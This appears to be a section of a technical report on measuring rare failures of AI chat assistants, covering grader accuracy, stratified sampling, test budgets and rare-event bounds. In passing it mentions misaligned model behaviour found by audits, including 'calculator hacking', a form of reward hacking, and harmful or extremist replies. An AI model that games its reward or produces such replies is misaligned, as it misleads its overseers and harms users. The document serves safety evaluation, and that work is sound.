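Testers also have to choose how much of the conversation the grader reads. The grader in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) saw each exchange with a summary of the user's situation but without the earlier turns, so that impressions from those turns would not affect its verdict. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that when each exchange was graded separately, the average of these scores closely tracked the scores for whole conversations.

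Even if its scores are reliable on average, a grader that can't see the earlier turns will miss some serious failures. For example, lilies are poisonous to cats, but a recommendation of lilies looks harmless to a grader that never read about the user's cat. Testers can have the grader read the full history while judging one reply at a time, then grade the whole conversation separately for contradictions and forgotten instructions.

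A grader that cannot see the evidence may still appear to find failures. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support agent. Four types of these faults left the final reply unchanged. A grader given only the request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean versions just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Testers should therefore try a grader on matched clean conversations before they trust its catch rate.

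### False alarms

Grader errors distort the measured rate of a rare failure just as labelling errors distort the measured share of hostile users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's 10 million weekly conversations contains a failure. The grader catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the good conversations:

- 10,000 conversations contain a failure, and the grader catches 9,000 of them.
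- 9,990,000 do not, and the grader wrongly flags 9,990 of them.

Only 47 percent of the flags are correct, and the measured failure rate is 0.19 percent, almost double the true rate. Testers can correct the rate as they do the hostile share, by having people check a random sample that includes unflagged conversations. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, this correction does not work if the automatic check flags no failures, as happened in their batch of 100.

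Survival estimates are especially sensitive to false alarms, because a small error rate per reply adds up over the turns. If 0.1 percent of replies trigger a false alarm, a flawless model will appear to fail in 4.9 percent of conversations by turn 50, which is more than the 4.4 percent in the worked example.

The accuracy assumed here is also optimistic. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four language models recognised 77 to 85 percent of the cases that clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports much worse results for incomplete medical answers. Clinicians using a language model would still have had to review more than 90 percent of all answers to catch 90 percent of the incomplete ones.

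A low false-alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. Mohammadi found no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that shows only that the rate was probably below 3.6 percent. If the rate were 3.6 percent, about 2 in 100 flags from the imaginary assistant's traffic would be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean conversations with no false alarms.

### Whether graders do worse on long transcripts

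Most of the evidence suggests that graders do worse on long transcripts, but little of it comes from chat. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight graders on agents that operate a computer. On tasks of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent, and the share of failed tasks that graders marked as successful rose from 20 to 37 percent. *OSReward* attributes this to the input, since the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task was completed. In a separate test, showing graders more of the final screenshots, up to 16, did not consistently help.

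Domhan and Zhu (2025) found a similar problem in grading translations. Language models marked fewer errors when they read longer texts, although a good grader should find the same errors however much text it gets at once. If the same happens with chat, a model could seem to improve as conversations get longer only because the grader misses more errors.

Survival analysis requires the exact turn where a failure began, which is harder to identify than whether a failure occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared three ways of using a language model to find the decisive mistake in a failed agent run, and all three were almost never right on the longest logs. Newer methods do better but are still unreliable. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a new method found the exact step in 24.1 percent of 1,140 long failed runs, compared with 13.2 percent for the best existing method.

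Locating failures in ordinary dialogues may be easier. *DialFork* (2026) measured how often a grader agreed with people about the turn where a failure began. Agreement was 0.82, close to the 0.89 between people, but the comparison used only 25 conversations.

*ObjexMT* (2025) found the opposite trend. Language models had to work out a hostile user's goal, and their accuracy rose from 33 percent on the shortest quarter of transcripts to 81 percent on the longest. But the longest quarter included transcripts as short as 4,000 characters, or about two pages. At that length, extra text mostly provides more clues, so the result is weak evidence about 100-turn conversations.

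Differences in content can also look like an effect of length. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) grouped 4,982 agent runs by length and found that the trend in grader accuracy changed with the mix of benchmarks in each group. A better test would place the same failure in short and long versions of the same conversation.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (November 2026) argues that a grader's error rates depend on the transcripts it reads, so testers cannot in general assume they will be the same for another agent. A company that has checked its grader on the old model's three-turn chats therefore still has to check it on the new model's long ones. The paper includes a plan for an experiment on trajectory length but no results yet.

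## Dividing the test budget between short and long conversations

A test conversation of 100 turns costs about as much to run as 100 conversations of one turn, so a company with a fixed budget has to give up many short tests for each long one. The best split depends on what the company wants to learn. For the imaginary assistant, the best share of long conversations is 0.3 percent for one purpose and 23 percent for another.

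The calculation requires guessing the failure rate in each length class. The next table uses assumed rates for one type of serious failure and takes its other inputs from the length profile.

| Length class | Share of conversations | Mean turns | Assumed failure rate | Failures per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 59% | 1 | 0.01% | 590 |
| 2 to 10 turns | 37.3% | 3 | 0.05% | 1,865 |
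| 11 to 50 turns | 3.5% | 20 | 0.4% | 1,400 |
| More than 50 turns | 0.2% | 100 | 3% | 600 |
| All | 100% | 2.61 | 0.045% | 4,455 |

Only one conversation in 500 goes past 50 turns, but these conversations supply 13 percent of the failures.

### Sampling by class and weighting the results

In *proportional sampling*, testers draw conversations at their natural frequency and use the raw failure rate as their estimate. Williams and colleagues, who sampled ChatGPT messages uniformly, acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest skewing the sample towards places where failures are more likely, then correcting for the skew.

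*Stratified sampling* is the simplest way to do that. Testers choose how many conversations to run in each length class, draw them at random within the class, and weight each class by its real share:

overall failure rate = sum over classes of (share of real conversations × failures found ÷ conversations tested)

Suppose testers run 2,500 conversations in each class and find 0, 1, 10 and 75 failures. The raw rate is 86 in 10,000, or 0.86 percent. The weighted estimate is

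0.59 × 0 + 0.373 × 0.0004 + 0.035 × 0.004 + 0.002 × 0.03 = 0.035%

This is much closer to the true 0.045 percent. The remaining error comes from the two shortest classes, where 2,500 conversations are too few to measure such low rates.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of this kind of estimate. When the sample is a tiny part of all conversations, it simplifies to

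variance = sum over classes of (share² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the class's failure rate and n the number of conversations tested. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

*Importance weighting* extends the correction to samples in which the chance of selection varies between conversations, for example because testers favour those with a high risk score. Each conversation's weight is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test sample. In a stratified sample, all conversations in a class have the same weight, and the two methods give the same estimate.

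### The best split for estimating the overall rate

Survey statisticians have a formula for dividing a fixed budget when some classes cost more to sample than others. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives it in this form:

number tested in a class ∝ class size × standard deviation ÷ √(cost per conversation)

The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is √(p(1 − p)). The table applies the formula to the assistant, with the test budget measured in turns.

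| Length class | Share | Standard deviation | √cost | Share × standard deviation ÷ √cost | Best share of test conversations | Resulting share of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 0.59 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.005900 | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 to 10 turns | 0.373 | 0.0224 | 1.73 | 0.004814 | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 11 to 50 turns | 0.035 | 0.0631 | 4.47 | 0.000494 | 4.4% | 29.4% |
| More than 50 turns | 0.002 | 0.1706 | 10 | 0.000034 | 0.3% | 10.1% |
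| All | 1 | | | 0.011242 | 100% | 100% |

The longest class fails 300 times as often as the shortest but gets only 0.3 percent of the test conversations, slightly more than its 0.2 percent share of real ones. This is because the allocation depends on the standard deviation, which is only 17 times as large, and dividing by the square root of the cost removes most of that difference.

When failures are rare, the standard deviation is close to √p, so testers should sample each class in proportion to its natural share times the square root of its failures per turn. In the example, failures per turn only triple from the shortest class to the longest. If they were the same in every class, proportional sampling would be almost exactly the best plan.

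The result depends on how the company counts cost. If its main expense were human reviewers paid a flat fee per conversation, the longest class would get 2 percent. Grading involves a similar trade-off. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule for dividing money between cheap automatic scores and expensive, trusted labels. In the paper, 5 percent of the cases had expensive labels, although the rule gave about 17 percent as the most accurate share. The smaller share was still enough to rank systems with 94 percent accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every case.

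### Why proportional sampling is hard to beat

With a budget of 300,000 turns, the standard error is 13.8 percent of the true overall rate under the best split and 13.9 percent under proportional sampling. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, proves that precision hardly changes near the best compromise between proportional sampling and the most precise split. Testers who want a single overall rate therefore have little reason to fine-tune the split.

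Testers can still get a poor estimate if they give every class the same number of conversations. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to an exam-style benchmark by how confident the model claimed to be, then simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional numbers and 2.41 with the theoretically best allocation. Drawing 200 answers at random without grouping them would have given an error of about 2.8 points, which is smaller than the error from sampling the groups equally.

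The theoretically best split also depends on each class's standard deviation, which testers don't know before the test. A small pilot may not give a useful estimate when failures are rare. With 100 pilot conversations in each of the assistant's classes, there would be a 67 percent chance of seeing no failure in the 11-to-50-turn class, and a higher chance in the shorter ones. A class with no failures would have an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the formula would give it no further tests. The previous model's failure rates are a better starting point, provided every class keeps a minimum number of tests. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates the estimated standard deviations as results come in.

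Such adaptive plans have a mixed record. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which model outputs people should grade. The reference method grouped outputs by automatic score and sampled the groups proportionally. One adaptive method beat a random-sampling control on 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat the proportional reference on only four. Another used a pilot to cautiously adjust how many outputs to sample from each group. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Even where it helped, the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time.

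### When some failures matter more

Now suppose that a failure in the longest class does 100 times as much harm as a failure in any other class, perhaps because it typically involves a user in crisis. The company wants to estimate total harm, which comes to 590 + 1,865 + 1,400 + 600 × 100 = 63,855 units a week. The longest class accounts for 94 percent of it.

In the allocation formula, severity multiplies the standard deviation. The longest class's term rises from 0.000034 to 0.003412, and the sum of the four terms from 0.011242 to 0.014620:

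- Share of test conversations: 0.003412 ÷ 0.014620 = 23.3%
- Average cost of a test conversation: 0.404 × 1 + 0.329 × 3 + 0.034 × 20 + 0.233 × 100 = 25.4 turns
- Share of turns: 23.3 ÷ 25.4 = 92%

The factor of 100 is a judgment about harm and cannot be derived from a sampling formula. With a factor of 10, the longest class would get 3 percent of conversations and 53 percent of turns.

*GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of elderly people using chatbots, based its weights on a survey. Sixty people rated types of risk from 1 (slightly harmful) to 7 (extremely harmful), and the researchers set the target number of test prompts for each type in proportion to its average rating. Self-harm and suicide scored highest, at 6.64. Surveying people is better than letting one engineer choose the weights, but with this method no harm can get more than seven times the weight of another, so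 a company that thinks a death is thousands of times worse than a rude reply needs a different scale.

### One budget, different aims

The next table compares five ways of spending 300,000 turns. The errors are standard errors, expressed as a percentage of the true value.

| Plan | Test conversations | More than 50 turns | Error in overall failure rate | Error in total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
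| Proportional | 115,000 | 230 | 14% | 35% |
| Best for the overall rate | 100,300 | 304 | 14% | 31% |
| Equal numbers in each class | 9,700 | 2,419 | 48% | 11% |
| Best for total harm | 11,800 | 2,756 | 43% | 11% |
| Half the turns on each "best" plan | 56,000 | 1,530 | 18% | 14% |

The best plan for estimating the overall rate is poor at estimating total harm, and vice versa. Under the plan for the overall rate, testers would expect about nine failures among the 304 longest conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval for conversations of that length would be about 310 to 1,100 failures a week, which is a weak basis for promising to limit severe harm. The best plan for total harm narrows that interval to between 490 and 740.

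Splitting the turns equally between the two plans works surprisingly well. Testers pool the conversations within each class and apply the same class weights, which is valid because both plans sample at random within each class. This is probably the best of the five plans for a company that needs both numbers.

The choice of plan also affects the chance of finding an unknown failure. If a failure occurs in one of every 500 conversations past 50 turns and nowhere else, the proportional plan has a 37 percent chance of producing it at least once, while the plan for total harm has a more than 99 percent chance. Testers who only want examples of failures don't need to calculate a rate, so they can skew the sample further towards hostile users or topics that caused trouble before.

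In a random sample of their companion-app data, Behnam and colleagues found only 40 messages that depended on something outside the current thread, so they searched all 11,581 remaining user messages and found 364 more. This gave them enough messages to compare systems, but they calculated the frequency of such messages from the random sample alone.

### Results reported without weights

If testers ran equal numbers of conversations in each length class but forgot to weight the results, the assistant's failure rate would look about 19 times too high. Pooling Behnam and colleagues' two samples would have caused a similar error, raising the estimated share of messages that need older context from 3.4 to 26.4 percent.

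*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) shows the correction on real data. It looked for security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that people add to AI agents. Only 11.5 percent of skills contain scripts, but the researchers made them 40 percent of a sample to study their flaws. Each skill with a script therefore got a weight of 0.115 ÷ 0.40 = 0.29, and each skill without one got 0.885 ÷ 0.60 = 1.48. Another set of weights corrected for the websites the skills came from. Together, the weights lowered the estimated share of skills with flaws from 38.7 to 27.3 percent, close to the 26.1 percent that automated detection found in the full collection.

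Combining separate weights like this is risky when the properties are related. In the imaginary assistant, 10 percent of the longest conversations are hostile, compared with 1 percent of all conversations. Multiplying separate weights for length and hostility would give long, hostile conversations a tenth of the weight they should have, so testers need to know the share of conversations with each combination of length and hostility.

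Mild oversampling distorts results much less. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), the most important items made up 63 percent of the test questions but 57 percent of the population. Correcting for this changed the main result, a gap of 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01.

### Extreme weights

Weighting makes estimates unreliable when a few conversations represent a very large group. Suppose a filter flags 1 percent of conversations as risky, and testers draw 990 flagged conversations and only 10 others. Each of those 10 represents 9.9 percent of all traffic, so a single failure among them would raise the estimated failure rate by 9.9 percentage points.

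The *effective sample size* gives warning of this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is about 10, although testers ran 1,000 conversations. It is only a rough guide because it ignores how failures vary between groups, but testers should report it along with the largest weight.

Moderate weights don't guarantee a correct answer either. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studied the bias from examining a model's reasoning only on problems it solved correctly. Its weights were moderate, with an effective sample size of 472 and a maximum of 3.83, but they removed only 23 percent of the bias. They adjusted only for the number of steps in a problem. Weighting by conversation length would similarly leave errors if the long test conversations came from the wrong users or covered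 the wrong topics.

Weighting items individually can also fail because testers use a poor guide to choose them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a weaker model's uncertainty to predict where a stronger one would make mistakes. With a separate weight for each question, the method did no better than random sampling. Grouping the questions and weighting by group saved an average of 22.9 percent of the labelling budget. The grouped version also kept sampling rates fairly close, since its formula never sampled one group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from the effects of rounding and limits on group size.

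The most ambitious methods weight the model's own outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely. They then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

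This works only if the altered model can produce every reply the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model seldom produces some kinds of failure, those failures get enormous weights and the estimate can collapse. A related method searches for inputs that trigger a particular output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, this search often finds no such inputs and the method returns an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence of safety.

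Long conversations make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. If the altered model makes each reply 1.5 times less likely than the original does, a conversation with 50 such replies has a weight of 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically move effort towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in failure. Testers could plausibly do the same with conversations, for example by continuing each one that seems likely to fail five times from turn 20 and giving each copy a fifth of the weight. The copies would share their first 20 turns, so they would not count as five independent tests.

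### Empty cells

Dividing the profile by length, persistence and intent creates cells that a sample can easily miss. A proportional sample of 10,000 of the assistant's conversations would contain, on average, two that are hostile, persistent and longer than 50 turns, and there is a 14 percent chance that it would contain none. If all the failures in the longest class occurred in such conversations, 30 percent of them would contain a failure, but a sample that missed them would show no failures in that class.

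Leaving an empty cell out of the weighted sum treats its failure rate as zero. A sounder calculation allows any rate from 0 to 100 percent. This cell holds 0.02 percent of conversations, so it could add up to 0.02 percentage points to an overall rate of 0.045 percent. Testers should deliberately run conversations in the cell or report the wider range.

Some datasets have no conversations of the lengths testers need, so drawing more from them doesn't help. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tried to check whether its detector of accumulating risk worked equally well at every length. In one benchmark, all 750 risky conversations had three turns and all 1,050 safe ones had one, so a detector could have scored perfectly by counting turns. No conversation in the benchmark had more than five turns.

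*INSURE-Dial* (2026), a collection of real calls about patients' insurance, grouped calls by number of turns and other properties. When a group had too few calls, it added calls from the most similar group available. This is reasonable for building a varied benchmark, but in a forecast, filling the longest class with 45-turn conversations would hide the behavior in longer conversations that testers want to measure. Kireyev instead left six of the 19 combinations of model and user group out of the main results because they had too little data. Five had too few refusals, and the sixth had too few answers for comparison because the model refused 68 percent of the risky prompts.

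Sometimes testers have conversations from each length class but don't know each class's share of real use. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, sampled coding sessions from four length classes, the longest starting at 19 turns. They could not recover how common each class was in the full dataset, so they gave no estimate corrected for length. Anyone who publishes a stratified test set can prevent this problem by including the weights, as *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) did for its 64 short, 62 medium and 54 long conversations.

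### One user behind many long conversations

Suppose a company tests 300 long conversations, 150 from one user and one each from 150 other users. If results for the same user have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 conversations carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. If that user's conversations always pass or fail together, the 300 carry about as much information as four. The effective sample size formula doesn't account for this correlation because it depends only on the weights.

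Testers can limit how many conversations they take from each user, for example to five. If they still want to estimate the rate per conversation, they have to weight the ones they keep, so that each of the five from a heavy user with 150 conversations counts as 30. Without this weighting, the estimate moves towards the average user's experience, which is a different number, though it may be the one the company wants. Behnam and colleagues, whose data come mostly from two heavy users, report both kinds of average.

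The confidence interval should also reflect the clustering. A common method is to draw whole users at random from the test data, with replacement, recalculate the failure rate, and repeat this thousands of times. Gao and Chen resampled whole coding sessions and whole software repositories in the same way; one repository supplied 8,911 proposed code changes. Every interval was wider than it would have been if they had assumed independence, in one case by a factor of 14.

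Running the same test repeatedly creates a similar dependence. Tunctürk and colleagues asked three models to extract the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. They acknowledge that the 267 usable results could be equivalent to as few as nine independent ones. Repeated runs show how much a model's behaviour varies on one conversation, but to estimate a failure rate across all users, it is usually better to use the same turns for a new conversation from a new user.

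## How many conversations it takes to catch a rare failure

A failure that never appears in testing can still happen every week after release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that because people use language models so much, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

If the assistant has a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations of more than 50 turns and in no others, 20,000 such conversations a week would produce about 20 cases a week, or roughly 1,000 a year. Among all 10 million weekly conversations, the failure would occur in 1 in 500,000.

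### The chance of at least one sighting

If a failure has probability p in each test conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that none of n conversations contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The sample's coverage of that failure is therefore

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to the assistant.

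| | All lengths, at natural proportions | Longest class only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the failure per conversation | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Conversations for a 95% chance of one sighting | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| Mean turns per conversation | 2.61 | 100 |
| Turns to generate | 3.9 million | 300,000 |

Testing only the longest class takes 500 times fewer conversations, but each one is much longer, so the saving in turns is only about 13-fold. The saving equals one divided by the class's 7.7 percent share of all turns. If a class held half of all turns, the saving would be at most twofold, however rare its conversations were. Even with the saving, the 3,000 long conversations would use up the whole 300,000-turn budget from the earlier comparison of test plans.

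A sample that contains one failure on average will often contain none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful reply a day as 1. The average is one a day, but the formula gives a 63 percent chance of at least one, so more than a third of days would pass without any.

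Testers can reduce testing further if they can guess where the failure occurs. If all 20 weekly cases came from the 2,000 long conversations with persistent hostile users, the failure rate there would be 1 in 100, and about 300 conversations, or 30,000 turns, would be enough. If the cases instead came from lonely users with no hostile intent, those 300 conversations could not reveal the failure.

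Testers still need a large sample if they replay recorded prefixes. If the failure shows up in one reply per affected conversation, it appears in 1 in 100,000 replies in the longest class, so testers again have to generate about 300,000 replies. In a uniform sample of replies from all conversations, it appears in 1 in 1.3 million, which is much rarer than the 1 in 200,000 that OpenAI gives as the limit of its own replay method.

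### What a clean test rules out

The same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If n independent conversations contain no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 3,000 such conversations from the longest class, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 20 failures a week. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if it were 1 in 1,000, about one in 20 tests of this size would still find no failures.

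The multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6 for 99 percent confidence, and to 5.3 for 99.5 percent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used evaluations of size one million on templates for school mathematics problems. When a model made no errors, the paper gives an upper limit on its error rate of 0.00053 percent, or 5.3 in a million.

Evaluations of that size can also separate models that look the same in ordinary tests. On one template, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061 percent of the time. In a test of 1,000 attempts, each model would more likely than not make no errors. Mathematics problems are easy to test this way, though, because they are short and software can check the answers.

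### Why auditors may need ten sightings

An auditor who finds one strange reply may dismiss it as a fluke or a grading error. A pattern is easier to recognise but requires a larger sample. The number of cases in a sample varies around its average, n × p, so a 95 percent chance of at least ten cases requires an average of 15.7.

| Sightings required | Chance of getting them | Conversations from the longest class | Conversations at natural proportions |
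| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 95% | 9,200 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 95% | 15,700 | 7.9 million |
| 10 | 99.5% | 20,000 | 10 million |

The last row uses the rule that Williams and colleagues set for OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4. They predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. To calculate that rate, they assumed that the audit would find every new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new kinds.

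The limit on the number of kinds matters because every additional kind is another chance to miss something. If an audit had a 95 percent chance of catching each of ten independent kinds, it would miss at least one of them 40 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues therefore divided their 5 percent error allowance by ten, which left a 0.5 percent chance of missing any one kind. That requires an average of 20 cases per sample. With about 700,000 conversations sampled after release, the detectable rate is

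20 ÷ 700,000 = 0.00286 percent, or 1 in 35,000

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which supports the prediction. But a failure rate below the threshold can still produce many failures. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A failure just under the threshold would happen about 70,000 times a day if it occurred at the same rate across all those messages.

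Some failures that OpenAI already tracks are rarer than the threshold. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies. A new kind of failure at that rate would appear five or six times in the sample on average, so the audit would probably not find the ten examples it needs.

The imaginary assistant's failure is about 14 times rarer than the threshold. Even if auditors read every conversation in full, a natural sample of 700,000 conversations would contain an average of 1.4 cases and would almost never contain ten. OpenAI's graders labelled only the final reply, so they would also miss any case that came earlier in the conversation. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would need to audit a full week of traffic, or all 20,000 of that week's long conversations.

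Measuring a failure rate takes more data than detecting the failure. With ten observed failures, the standard error is still about a third of the estimated rate. Liu and colleagues use roughly this reasoning when they say that reliably estimating the rate of a 1-in-100,000 event takes about a million samples, which would contain ten cases on average.

### Failures that the grader misses

A missed failure has the same effect as a failure that never occurred in the test. If the grader catches a share s of failures, the formula becomes

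chance of a detected failure = 1 − (1 − s × p)ⁿ

If a grader catches only a fraction s of failures, the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one grows from 3/p to 3/(s × p), where p is the failure rate. For a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 long conversations, a grader that catches 90 percent of failures needs about 3,300 long conversations, and one that catches 20 percent needs 15,000. If the grader flags nothing in n conversations, the upper limit on the real failure rate is 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n.

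This correction assumes that the grader misses cases at random. If it never detects a particular kind of failure, s is zero and no sample is large enough, because the grader misses the tenth case for the same reason as the first. OpenAI's assumption that its audit finds everything that appears ten times is therefore the weakest part of its threshold. Williams and colleagues describe the evidence for the audit's sensitivity as limited because it comes from one relatively common behaviour, calculator hacking.

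A targeted sample is also easier to check by hand. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good conversations, the natural sample of 1.5 million produces about 1,500 false alarms and three real cases, while the sample of 3,000 long conversations produces about three false alarms and three real cases. If that error rate applies to each reply instead, the long sample produces nearly 300 false alarms.

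### Many conversations from few users

The formulas so far require independent conversations. The 19 people whose harmful chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had about 250 conversations each. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 conversations could come from only 12 people. If two conversations by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction gives

effective sample = 3,000 ÷ (1 + 249 × 0.1) = 116

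The effective sample size is about 1/26 of the actual size. If the sample contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

A correlation of 0.1 can mean that the risk is very uneven across users. Suppose that 99 in 100 users never encounter the failure and the remaining one encounters it in a tenth of their long conversations. The average is still 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the correlation within users is almost exactly 0.1. In a sample of 12 people, there is an 89 percent chance that none is susceptible, so the test has only an 11 percent chance of revealing the failure. With 3,000 conversations from 3,000 people, the chance of revealing it is 95 percent.

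Taking a few conversations from each person raises the total needed only slightly. With five per person, testers need about 3,650 conversations from 730 people for the same 95 percent chance, compared with about 75,000 conversations from 300 people at 250 per person.

Simulated conversations can be clustered too. If testers generate 3,000 conversations from 12 invented characters, the number of characters may limit coverage more than the number of conversations. Using one simulator for every character adds to the clustering, because any message the simulator never writes is missing from all 3,000 conversations.

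Repeating a single request thousands of times has a similar weakness. Angell and colleagues estimated how often several small open models gave harmful replies to 309 requests, then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful reply more likely. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful rewording. Ten thousand runs of the original wording without a harmful reply would not have revealed the risk from the rewording.

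### Why short tests do not bound long ones

A company that finds no failures in 3,000 conversations of ten turns has observed 30,000 clean turns. If the hazard is the same at every turn, the rule of three limits it to 1 in 10,000. Over 100 turns, the chance of a failure is then at most

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about later turns, which the company has not observed. The next table changes only that assumption.

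| Assumed hazard | 95% upper limit over 100 turns |
| --- | --- |
| The same at every turn | 1% |
| Rises in proportion to the turn number | 9% |
| Rises with the square of the turn number | 59% |
| Can take any value after turn ten | 100% |

The test supports only the last row without an extra assumption. If the hazard were zero for the first ten turns and 1 in 1,000 per turn after that, 8.6 percent of 100-turn conversations would fail, but ten-turn tests would find no failures. A falling hazard would make the 1 percent limit conservative, but Bogdanov and colleagues found late peaks in some models, which is a reason not to assume that the hazard falls.

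Even if the hazard were constant, short tests would need as many turns as long ones. To bring the upper limit on the chance of failure over 100 turns down to 1 in 1,000, the company would need 30,000 clean conversations of ten turns, or 300,000 turns in total. The same number of turns would make 3,000 conversations of 100 turns, which would provide the evidence without assuming a constant hazard. Short conversations take somewhat less computation because the model has less text to reread at each turn, but that modest reduction doesn't justify such a strong assumption.

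Mathematical safety guarantees also weaken as conversations get longer. If every reply is safe with probability at least q, whatever came before, a conversation of k turns is safe with probability at least qᵏ. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that this simple bound shrinks exponentially with length. A guarantee of 99.9 percent per reply becomes 90 percent over 100 turns and 74 percent over 300. Here q is the lowest probability of a safe reply in any state the conversation can reach, including states that arise only after turn ten.

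The paper tightens the bound by dividing conversations into types of exchange and bounding the risk within each type and in shifts from one type to another. It also models how the safety margin changes over the conversation. In experiments with six language models, actual safety was better than the guaranteed minimum. Testers would probably still need long conversations to learn how the margin changes.

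Multiplying risks per turn also assumes that each failure can be traced to a single turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes conversations in which every exchange stays below the risk threshold but the whole becomes unsafe, for example because harmless pieces of information add up. Grading ten-turn excerpts would miss such a failure even if the excerpts came from long conversations.

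### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Ordinary tests record only whether a reply failed. A clean reply to a query with a 1 percent risk then looks the same as a clean reply to a query with no risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. When n queries each get one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

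1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. Much of the risk often comes from the few highest ones. A larger set of queries will usually include riskier queries than any in a small test, and the method forecasts how risky they will be.

It uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

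ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for queries ten times as rare. On the extended line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

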